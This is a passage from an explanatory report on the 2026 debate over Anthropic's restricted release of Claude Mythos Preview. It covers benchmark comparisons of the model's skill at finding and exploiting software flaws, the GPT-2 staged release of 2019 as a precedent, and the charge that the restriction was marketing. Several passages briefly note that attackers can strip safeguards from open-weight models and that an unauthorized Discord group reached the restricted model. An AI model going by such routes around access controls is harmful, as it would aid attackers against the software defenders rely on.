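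On the OpenBSD flaw, the same model went from no successes in eight attempts to three in three, apparently because it worked through the file piece by piece. That supports Fort's view that the harness matters a great deal. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* also describes how the security engineer Niels Provos used a harness with Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 to replicate findings like those from Mythos Preview.

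In Vidoc's other tests, GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts. Both models found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, but only partly identified flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another cryptography library. The testers knew beforehand which file to scan, and they did not report how many false alarms the same procedure would raise elsewhere.

Cost alone would not have stopped someone from searching more widely. Vidoc paid less than $30 to scan a file, so a thousand files would cost at most $30,000, not much more than Anthropic spent searching OpenBSD. Sorting the results would also take expert time, but how much is unknown.

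The vulnerabilities AISLE found itself are better evidence than its replication, because nobody told its system where the flaws were. Fort reported that since mid-2025 the company had found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects. They included all 12 that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed in one security release. AISLE used models from several developers and found that Anthropic's did not consistently do better than the others. In a later comparison, AISLE credited itself and Anthropic with three published FreeBSD vulnerabilities each in the same release cycle. AISLE chose that comparison, and six flaws are too few to rank the two companies, but AISLE's three show that an outsider could still find new flaws in code that Anthropic had searched.

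Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* is less convincing. It ranked Mythos 15th out of 17 at finding a type of flaw that exposes one user's records to another, and an open-weight model beat Mythos for $4.29 a run. But an AI judge graded Mythos while a fixed matching rule graded the others, and Mythos was looking for many types of flaw at once.

### The curl scan

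The sceptics gained another example in May, when the scan of curl found only one real vulnerability, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg concluded on daniel.haxx.se that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". In the same post, Stenberg wrote that AI tools in general were far better than traditional code analysers and that "all modern AI models are good at this now".

Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. But curl is unusual. Developers have rewritten its roughly 176,000 lines of code about four times on average, and at least three AI security tools had already examined it. Stenberg noted that the model might do much better on other code, and Mozilla did report far more findings in Firefox.

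Curl may also have had more vulnerabilities than Mythos Preview found. In October, Stenberg announced on daniel.haxx.se that the next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of high severity. Some may have entered the code after May. If most were already there, the scan missed them, and its short list of findings is better explained by the model's limits than by the quality of curl.

### Was GPT-5.5 just as good?

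The sceptics also had a newer comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several cybersecurity benchmarks, and no wave of disastrous attacks followed when OpenAI sold it to the public. If the two models were equally capable, Anthropic's caution looked unnecessary.

Epoch AI examined this argument in June. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits, into one index. Such an index makes it possible to compare models that have not all taken the same tests. Epoch then compared each model's score with the steady upward trend since early 2025.

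Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two models came out within weeks of each other, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 equaled roughly four months of ordinary progress. The intervals overlap, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

One reason Epoch gave for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 having looked equal was that testers had used two different versions of Mythos Preview. Some had an early checkpoint, which is a copy saved partway through development, and others had the stronger version that Glasswing partners received in April. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, so some critics had made a correct comparison, but not with the stronger version.

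The other reason was that several benchmarks were close to saturation, the point at which models can hardly score any higher. Epoch estimated that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym are described too vaguely to solve reliably, so even a perfect model would score about 95%. If two strong models both score close to the maximum, the test cannot show how far apart they are.

Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 on harder tests. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no*, a penetration tester's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that Mythos Preview took full control in 16 to 18 of the 41 ExploitBench cases, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. These counts differ slightly from Anthropic's, but the ratio is large in both.

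Epoch's work also affects how to interpret the ExploitGym result. The benchmark's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws can be turned into the required exploit. If the figure is 65%, about 584 are solvable, and Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 27% of those. Opus 4.6 solved under 3%.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and the British institute's cyber ranges. Anthropic ran its own models on the first three, a weakness that the interval doesn't fully capture. But Mythos Preview also leads on the British ranges, and its lead on the exploit tests is too large for a modest error to remove.

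The forum review also cites the security company XBOW, which had access to Mythos Preview and found it substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible flaws, especially when it could read the source code. Mythos Preview clearly beat GPT-5.5 when both judged websites from their code alone. XBOW still thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes because it was much cheaper. A defender with a fixed budget might find more flaws by running GPT-5.5 many more times.

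### More flaws, or more money?

Epoch found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it counted the high and critical vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch expected the figures to rise further, because a flaw often enters the public record some time after its discovery.

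Such a jump could come from a better model or from a bigger search. A team that usually finds one serious flaw for every $1,000 it spends will find 3.6 times as many if it spends 3.6 times as much, even with the same tools. Project Glasswing's usage credits and OpenAI's Daybreak programme both added to the total spending. Some of the organisations also used several models. Palo Alto Networks, for example, said Anthropic's and OpenAI's models together did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

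The count alone cannot separate these causes, but a comparison with equal budgets could. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that earlier models were already very good too. It thought the main improvements were fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Part of this advantage probably comes from the model's skill with exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. The advantage could matter more than a longer list of flaws to a maintainer with hundreds of reports to read.

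### How long could withholding help?

The sceptics' evidence weakens Anthropic's claim to a unique ability, but it also supports part of the case for restricting the model. Schneier pointed out that finding and fixing a flaw is easier for an AI than finding and exploiting one, which gives defenders an advantage for now. Fort likewise argued that defenders seldom need a complete exploit. If both are right, defenders outside Project Glasswing could do much of their work with models already on sale, while attackers would lack the ability Anthropic was withholding. Selling Mythos Preview openly would then have helped attackers more than defenders.

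That argument has limits, because a skilled attacker can find a flaw with a public model and write the exploit by hand. The restriction therefore mainly stops people without that skill and slows down those who have it. Defenders also lose a tool that can save them hours of checking by proving a flaw is real.

Any benefit from withholding Mythos Preview lasts only until other models catch up. If progress follows Epoch's trend, they would reach its April level by about November 2026, plausibly between July 2026 and May 2027. A competitor that stayed as far ahead of the trend as GPT-5.5 would get there in August or September. Open-weight models matter most to attackers, who can remove their safeguards, but these models tend to reach the same level later. Ptacek expected Chinese open-weight models to match the leading models within nine months, which would mean matching Mythos Preview by early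 January 2027.

The earliest of these dates leave little time for repairs. Anthropic's 135-day repair limit ran out on 20 August for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, around the time a fast competitor could have caught up. For a flaw reported in June, the limit ran out in October.

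## Is the comparison with GPT-2 in 2019 fair?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released that version nine months later, and no visible disaster followed. In 2026 some commentators cited this as a reason to distrust Anthropic's warning, while others used it to show how much better Anthropic's evidence was.

### The staged release of GPT-2

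OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The model could continue an opening sentence with paragraphs that sounded human, but only about half its attempts were reasonable, even on familiar topics. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, listed the misuses the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing.

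OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the training code, the data and the full model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. It called this an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped to limit how many did so at first while people discussed the consequences. OpenAI's post announcing the decision does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* blamed headlines for persuading the public that OpenAI had built a text generator that dangerous.

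In May the company settled on what it called a staged release, publishing the model in steps and studying misuse between them. The four versions came out as follows:

- February 2019: 124 million parameters
- May: 355 million
- August: 774 million
- November: 1.5 billion, the full model

Four research organisations studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. Researchers at Cornell University showed people GPT-2 articles that a person had selected as suitable. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In a later survey, people rated the text's credibility on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model was roughly twice the size of the 774-million version but scored only 0.19 points higher, which OpenAI gave as one reason for releasing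 it.

Other findings were less comforting. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but in August it had estimated that a practical detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. On a website with a million genuine posts a day, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of them.

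Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019) looked for actual misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misuse, which they attributed to the press coverage. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. The researchers found no direct misuse in public forums and only a few explicit plans, but they acknowledged that they could not see much of what state-backed groups were doing.

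OpenAI also wanted to learn whether competing developers could coordinate. In August it called this "difficult, but possible". It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had held back large models of their own. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, dropped a plan to publish a replica after talking to other researchers. But two students from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a similar model that month, partly to show that they could. According to the newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI*, neither had a background in language modelling.

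Coordination had therefore worked with several groups, but the one group it failed with put a comparable model online three months before OpenAI released its own. Solaiman and colleagues also reported that they could find out little about how far other replication efforts had got. Before the announcement, OpenAI hadn't known how soon another laboratory would have such a model. It recommended better communication between developers, since the effect of one company's restraint depends on what the others publish.

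### Critics and defenders in 2019

Within a day, many researchers objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science, in a tweet that the technology site Packt Hub reprinted. Mark Riedl wrote that withholding the model inflated its importance and let the company "talk about saving the world". The EFF, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without giving evidence.

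On the other side, the Stanford student Eric Zelikman answered an open letter that had asked OpenAI to release the full model. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, he worried most about astroturfing, or faking popular support. Almost identical comments had exposed a campaign against American net neutrality rules, and GPT-2 could have made every comment different. Zelikman expected someone to reproduce the model within months but still supported the restriction, because he thought the field should practise on low-stakes cases before it faced harder ones.

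In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) estimated that another organisation could train the model for about $50,000 in computing costs, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding it would therefore give everyone else at least a couple of months to prepare. Howard compared this to computer security, where researchers are expected to warn people about a flaw before publishing the details. But a foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford $100,000, while many potential defenders could not. Howard was unsure what was best ("Frankly, I don't know"), because releasing the model would bring misuse sooner, while withholding it would leave fewer defences.

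In August, after the replicas had appeared, Chip Huyen, a deep learning engineer at Nvidia, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the staged release had not been particularly useful "because the work is very easily replicable". Huyen added that it might still set a precedent for future projects. Cohen, one of the Brown students, thought the restriction had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising text that such models had written.

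Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the GPT-2 decision as a way to gain experience. He argued that if the field was going to build much more powerful systems, it would need precedents for handling them, and he saw no option but to create some. Clark left OpenAI in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. He became its Head of Public Benefit in March 2026, a month before the company announced Claude Mythos Preview.

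### Safeguards first, then release

The industry adopted what The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes as "secure and then release" instead of OpenAI's method. Developers had experts attack a model before launch, trained it to refuse dangerous requests, published a system card and then put the model on sale. Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, traced OpenAI's own version, which he called iterative deployment, to the worry over GPT-2. Under iterative deployment, a company releases successive models and learns from how people use them.

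This became easier when developers started to offer models as hosted services. With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests. A company that hosts its model can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, none of which is possible once people have downloaded the weights. Some developers published weights anyway, and others lost control of them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

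Anthropic's decision in April 2026 departed from this pattern, but its plan for ending the restriction would restore it. Companies could still follow Huyen's precedent when their safeguards weren't ready. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI's next major model would show whether Anthropic's restraint had become a norm. Within weeks OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale, but that model was weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits, so its release was an imperfect test.

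The issue returned on 24 November, when Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models (summarised in Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models*, 2026).

### One precedent, two arguments

In April, the student columnist Huxley Westemeier (2026) cited GPT-2 as a reason for doubt, because the predicted catastrophe had never arrived and the model now seemed about as threatening as a phone's autocomplete. He accepted that Mythos Preview was far more impressive, but argued that its abilities were less exclusive than Anthropic implied and that a reputation for danger made the company more attractive to customers.

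Others dropped the qualification. *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) quotes Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who in May called "too dangerous to release" "a move the industry has pulled before". Gary Marcus went further in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* in June, after Anthropic had released a related model to the public. He noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark had all signed OpenAI's 2019 post and were now at Anthropic, and accused them of running "literally the same play for seven years", which he summed up as "scare, hype, release".

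The Decoder contrasted the two cases, writing that GPT-2 had produced "passable text at best", whereas Anthropic could point to real flaws in important software and to working exploits. It quoted Simon Willison, who acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous is a good way to attract attention but expected that "in this case" the caution was justified.

The Economist's *Mythical monster* (2026) also began with GPT-2. It noted that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, had said the world needed time to prepare, and that far more powerful models had since appeared without causing catastrophe. "This time, he might be right," it continued, citing the seriousness of the flaws and the willingness of other companies, including Anthropic's competitor Google, to join Project Glasswing.

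The flaws are a better reason than the partners' participation. Other organisations also supported OpenAI's caution in 2019, and some held back their own models, but the danger from GPT-2 turned out to be small. The Glasswing partners' participation carries somewhat more weight because they could test Mythos Preview on their own code, but they also received free usage credits.

### How similar were the two decisions?

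| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Cheap disinformation, impersonation and spam | Attacks on software before defenders can patch it |
| Evidence at the announcement | Samples of text, language benchmarks and a generator of product reviews | Test results, working exploits and a few patched flaws that outsiders could inspect |
| What the company withheld | Downloadable weights, training code and data | Access to a hosted model |
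| Who had access meanwhile | Smaller versions for everyone, larger ones for research partners | About 50 organisations, for defensive work |
| Ease of replication | About $50,000 to $100,000; students published a similar model within about six months | Only for developers near the frontier; Epoch AI's trend points to about November 2026 |
| Planned end | At first, a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months; from May, release in steps | Sale of comparable models once safeguards are ready, with no date |
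| Time to public release | Nine months | Two months, for a related model with added safeguards |

The two cases differ most in their evidence. OpenAI showed that GPT-2 could write fluent text and asked readers to imagine what a propagandist would do with it. The closest it came to demonstrating misuse was retraining a version on Amazon reviews to write new ones that matched a chosen star rating. Anthropic directly tested whether its model could exploit software flaws. Its tests had weaknesses, and most of the flaws the model found were still secret in April, but a working exploit is much more direct evidence of danger than fluent text.

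The comparison favours OpenAI in one respect. Nobody can recall published weights, so a mistake in 2019 would have been permanent, which gave OpenAI a reason to be careful even with a weak model. Anthropic could have sold access to Mythos Preview, watched what happened and withdrawn it if necessary. Its case for withholding therefore depends more on how much damage attackers could do in the first weeks, and on the claim that its filters weren't good enough to stop them.

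Hosting also helps explain why a more dangerous model reached the public sooner. *Behold Mythos!* describes Claude Fable 5, released two months after the announcement, as a public version with safeguards. Anthropic had therefore not simply changed its mind about the same product, although Marcus treated the two-month gap as proof that the original warning had been hollow. OpenAI could not have protected GPT-2 in this way in 2019 without giving up its plan to publish the weights.

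Amodei later gave a different figure for the delay, saying in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months (reported by Ana Maria Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). That roughly fits a count from late February, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version, rather than from 7 April.

The two delays also allowed different kinds of preparation. Nine months of work on GPT-2 produced a better understanding of machine-written text and a detector too inaccurate to use alone, and better models would soon make detection even harder. A software patch lasts longer, because a fixed flaw stays fixed on every computer that installs the update, however good the next model is. Even a short delay can therefore have lasting benefits for computer security, if people use it to fix flaws.

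### Why did GPT-2 do so little harm?

GPT-2 led to little of the harm predicted in 2019, but on its own this is weak evidence that Anthropic's warning is false, because the two warnings concern different models and different kinds of harm. What we can learn from GPT-2 about Claude Mythos Preview depends on why so little harm occurred.

OpenAI may have overestimated the danger. The best evidence comes from after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model and no wave of abuse on the feared scale followed. Before then, the restriction itself could have prevented abuse. Altman called the fear "a misplaced worry" on 26 April 2026, during the debate over Mythos Preview, when he had a commercial interest in making Anthropic, a competitor, look overcautious. But Clark had conceded much the same in 2024, when he was working for Anthropic.

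The delay may also have prevented some harm, so the absence of a disaster does not by itself show that it was unnecessary. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) described the staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI did learn things in that time that informed its later decisions, but there is little sign that the delay stopped any attacks. The would-be abusers OpenAI observed lacked the skill to do much, and better-equipped groups could have trained their own model.

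Jack Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, suspected that the slow release of GPT-2 had backfired because people built replicas to prove OpenAI wrong. In April 2026, security companies similarly hurried to reproduce Anthropic's findings with public models, although they also had products to sell.

Clark also doubted that a restriction could have worked for long. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost an estimated $50,000, and Clark calculated that the same job would cost about $250 five years later. That is a 200-fold drop, or a halving about every eight months. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the new cost at $20. A company can only delay the spread of a technology that gets cheaper this quickly.

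Clark wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems and with less serious effects than he had expected. OpenAI had not listed the most disruptive use, which was mass-producing low-grade text to make money online.

Clark thought OpenAI had made this mistake by asking what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the technology. Few groups have the skills of a leading AI company. Abuse became common only after products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use.

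These explanations are compatible. OpenAI seems to have been wrong about how dangerous GPT-2 was but mostly right about how people would misuse its successors. Of the three explanations, the claim that the delay itself prevented harm has the weakest evidence.

If Anthropic repeated OpenAI's mistake in 2026, Mythos Preview would have done little damage if sold openly, and cheaper, simpler models would do more damage later. Anthropic is less likely to have misjudged the model's abilities, because it tested what the model could already do. Those tests are much weaker evidence of how many criminals would bother to use it. The engineers without security training who obtained a working exploit overnight worked for an AI company, so their success may not show what an ordinary criminal could do.

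Clark concluded in 2024 that AI developers had a poor record of predicting when harms would occur, on what scale and how severely. He also wrote that "strong claims demand strong evidence" and regretted that OpenAI had not run an experiment for each misuse it predicted. By that standard, Anthropic gave much better evidence of its model's abilities than OpenAI had in 2019, but it still only predicted the damage. Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reported that Clark made another prediction in April 2026, that other systems as powerful as Mythos would follow.

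### What can one false alarm show?

Clark and both Amodeis were among the seven people who wrote the 2019 post, so its failure counts against their judgement, and Anthropic can't disown it just because it happened at another company. But the failure counts for less because OpenAI said at the time that it wasn't sure its decision was right, and the confident predictions of disaster came mostly from headlines.

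One case is also a very small sample. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since OpenAI withheld GPT-2. "The same play for seven years" is therefore an exaggeration, at least if it refers to actually withholding models. A reader commenting on an April post by Marcus offered another precedent, the 2024 rumours that OpenAI's "strawberry" model, later called o1, was too dangerous to release, but a rumour is weaker evidence of a company's habits than a decision to withhold a model.

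Suppose someone considers every accuracy rate for such warnings, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. They would give the first warning a 50% chance of being right. If it proves false, that single false alarm should lower their estimate for the next warning to about 33%.

Direct evidence then changes those odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

If the test results are ten times as likely when the warning is right as when it is wrong, the odds rise from 1 to 2 to 10 to 2, or a probability of about 83%. Without the earlier false alarm, the probability would be about 91%. These numbers are invented, and someone who trusts Anthropic's tests less would use a number below ten. If the tests provide no evidence either way, the false alarm lowers the probability from 50% to 33%, a much larger drop.

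The GPT-2 comparison therefore matters most to people who cannot judge the new evidence for themselves. In April 2026 that was almost everyone, because Anthropic could not safely publish details of unpatched flaws.

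## Was the warning marketing, or a cover for scarce computing power?

People who could not check Anthropic's evidence in April 2026 could still ask what the company stood to gain from its warning. Some suspected that it called Claude Mythos Preview dangerous in order to advertise it. Others thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to sell such a large model and preferred to give security as its reason for withholding it.

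Both suspicions have some support. Anthropic gained a lot of publicity from the announcement, and it was probably short of computing power that spring. But neither explains why Anthropic still restricted hacking after it began selling a related model to the public in June.

### The charge of marketing

On 12 April, five days after the announcement, the Guardian described a publicity campaign by Anthropic and quoted scientists who suspected the company was trying to attract investment. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, so each had a strong reason to impress investors. The Decoder had predicted in March that both companies would time the release of their strongest models to suit those plans.

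OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, made a similar accusation in a memo to staff in mid-April. She wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and that OpenAI's "positive message" would win over time. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reported the memo along with a reply from Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wanted OpenAI's leaders to "stop caricaturing Anthropic" at a time when the two companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

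On 21 April, Sam Altman publicly accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in an episode of the Core Memory podcast, *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). Most reports repeated the phrase, including Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared the company to someone who warns of a bomb and has a bomb shelter for sale, though he granted that some safety concerns are real.

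The software consultancy Thoughtworks aired a milder version in a podcast episode on 30 April. The host, Nate Schutta, and his guest, Chris Kramer, accepted that Mythos Preview was finding real bugs. Kramer, who works on AI at the firm, called it "a stepping stone" and "not the doomsday AI". Schutta had heard from people in the industry that older models would have found most of the same bugs, and Kramer thought the main difference was that Mythos Preview found them in a reasonable time.

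Schutta asked why such a dangerous model hadn't been harder to reach, since a small group on the chat service Discord had got into it without permission. Kramer offered several possible reasons for the restriction. Developers might release powerful models slowly because people need time to learn to handle them safely. The announcement might be "a really clever marketing play", or Anthropic might be short of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and not want the public to know. Kramer doubted that the company had planted the March leak, and concluded that it was "hard to speculate".

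Kramer's historical example was wrong. He said OpenAI had withheld "GPT-3 or maybe GPT-4" as too powerful for the public, then released it three weeks later. OpenAI actually withheld GPT-2, and released the full version after nine months. A three-week delay would look like a publicity stunt, but OpenAI and its partners used the nine months to study misuse.

Schutta's question about the Discord group is a fair criticism of Anthropic's security but weak evidence about the company's sincerity. Companies often fail to protect things they care about. Anthropic, for example, accidentally exposed its plans for the launch two weeks beforehand.

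### Did Anthropic benefit?

Calling Anthropic's warning "marketing" can mean that the company benefited from it, that it gave the warning in order to benefit, or that it invented the danger. A roofer who warns a homeowner that the roof will leak this winter will earn money if the homeowner believes it, and may have given the warning only for that reason. But the roof may still be about to leak, and the best way to find out is to have it inspected by someone who doesn't sell roofs.

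Anthropic gained attention. On 5 May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, appeared on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan and a new partner of the company. Later that month Amodei was due to meet 50 heads of large European companies at an English country house, but he cut the trip short. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* that Mythos was why he had become so hard to meet. Her headline suggests that such attention does not always please customers.

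The company also attracted money. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* put its valuation in June at almost $1 trillion. As of April, Anthropic's latest reported annualized revenue (recent sales projected over twelve months) was $30 billion. Notes that mitchens84 compiled from press reports give $47 billion for May, an increase of more than half.

It is much harder to show that the warning caused this growth. In a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said revenue had more than tripled in the first three months of the year. That period ended a week before the announcement, and the public learned that the model existed only in the period's last few days. Investors therefore had a good reason to value the company highly, whatever it said about hacking.

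Anthropic also lost sales because of the restriction, since most people who read about the model could not buy it. If the warning raised revenue in April and May, it did so mainly by drawing customers to Anthropic's other models. Amodei told Chang that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published figures that separate the lost sales from the value of the publicity.

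### Was benefit the motive?

No public document settles what Anthropic's leaders wanted. The leaked draft of the launch post rules out the possibility that they made up the warning in April as an excuse, but it doesn't rule out a marketing motive, since launch posts are a form of marketing.

Anthropic's early comments to reporters were fairly calm. In March a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was being "deliberate about how we release it", and described testing with a small group of customers as standard industry practice. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to frighten people, it could have used the leak to do so.

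Anthropic's choice of figures in April looks more promotional. A company trying hard not to alarm people would have emphasized the number of distinct flaws the model could exploit in the Firefox test over the much larger number of exploits.

On stage on 5 May, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Amodei and Dimon whether the "freakout" over AI and computer security was warranted. Both avoided the question, according to *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

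Amodei answered the wider criticism in an August statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced. He agreed that the public had a negative view of AI but denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause, blaming a decades-old distrust of companies and governments. He also rejected suggestions that Anthropic run a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin". He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

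Amodei's answer concerns whether warnings damage the reputation of AI as a whole, so it leaves Altman's charge largely unanswered. A warning could damage the industry's reputation and still help the company that issues it, if customers conclude that this company has the most powerful model or is the most careful with it.

### Did Anthropic invent the danger?

On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison acknowledged that such warnings are "a great way to build buzz" but thought this one was probably justified.

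Willison checked one of Anthropic's claims himself. Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had described a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, so Willison looked for the repair. He found it in OpenBSD's public list of corrections, dated 25 March, a day before the first press report about the model. He then traced the program's history and found that most of the code around the repair was 25 to 27 years old. The flaw was therefore real and roughly as old as Anthropic had said.

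Willison had also noticed warnings that had nothing to do with Anthropic's launch. The Friday before, he had begun collecting statements from security professionals who were alarmed by the skill of recent models. One came from Daniel Stenberg of the curl project, who was spending hours a day on AI-assisted bug reports, many of them "really good". Willison concluded that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

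When Stenberg later complained about marketing, after the scan of curl in May, he was criticising the claim that this one model was exceptional. He still thought AI models in general had become good at finding flaws, so the danger and the marketing should be considered separately.

Among other critics, Heidy Khlaaf wanted false-positive rates before she would accept the count of vulnerabilities, and Bruce Schneier and Cal Newport doubted that the model was far ahead of its predecessors. Their objections support a charge that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But it is very hard to argue that Anthropic invented it altogether, because the model took over a simulated company network in tests run by an outside body, the British AI Security Institute.

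### What did OpenAI stand to gain?

Altman and Dresser were talking about a competitor that had just overtaken OpenAI, with reported annual revenue of $30 billion against OpenAI's $25 billion. Dresser also disputed that ranking in her memo, telling staff that Anthropic's figure was about $8 billion too high. Subtracting that amount would leave Anthropic at $22 billion, behind OpenAI.

The dispute was about accounting. Both companies sell some of their services through cloud providers, which keep a share of the money. Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay, and OpenAI counts what is left after Microsoft takes its share. American accounting rules allow either method, depending on the terms of the deal. Platformer noted that an anonymous source had given the news site Semafor the same $8 billion figure a week earlier, and that Semafor's figure came from OpenAI's own revenue. It was the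 extra revenue OpenAI would report if it used Anthropic's method, so Anthropic's revenue would not necessarily fall by the same amount under OpenAI's method.

Fortune's *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (2026) compared the two companies to feuding families. Given that rivalry, OpenAI's executives could be expected to describe Anthropic's warning as a sales trick. Competing with Anthropic doesn't make them wrong, but they offered no inside knowledge of its reasons, so readers have little cause to give their opinion extra weight.

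Altman was also in a weak position to object to frightening language because he had used it himself. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, collected examples from the previous decade. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he and Amodei signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project.

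Altman also had a personal reason to want calmer language. On 10 April, eleven days before the podcast came out, a man threw a petrol bomb at his house and then threatened to kill people at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman wrote that day that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". His remark about Anthropic is as consistent with that request as with OpenAI's commercial interest.

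OpenAI's conduct is more informative than its executives' remarks. In April and May 2026, it also limited some of its own models to selected users in cybersecurity and biology. If restricting a model is a marketing trick, OpenAI was using it too. The simpler explanation is that people at both companies thought some abilities were risky enough to justify vetting customers.

Altman could consistently reply that he had objected to the frightening sales pitch, not to the restriction. But that leaves little of the case against Anthropic's decision, because both companies were doing much the same thing with their products. However, OpenAI did sell its main model, GPT-5.5, to the general public, while Anthropic withheld its strongest general-purpose model from the public even for harmless uses.

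### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

Large language models run on specialised chips, and a company with a fixed number of them has to divide them among its customers. If Anthropic had too few chips in April, it could not have offered Mythos Preview to everyone even if the model had been harmless.

Several people said that Anthropic had too little computing power. Dresser called its failure to buy enough a strategic mistake and argued that customers could already see the effects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new Spud model will make all its products*. American officials agreed. At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to the model, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gave security and computing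 power as the reasons. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* noted that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors.

None of these sources was neutral. OpenAI was a competitor, and the government had spent months in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Anthropic denied the claim. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), published on 1 May, quotes a company spokesperson as saying "Compute is not a constraint".

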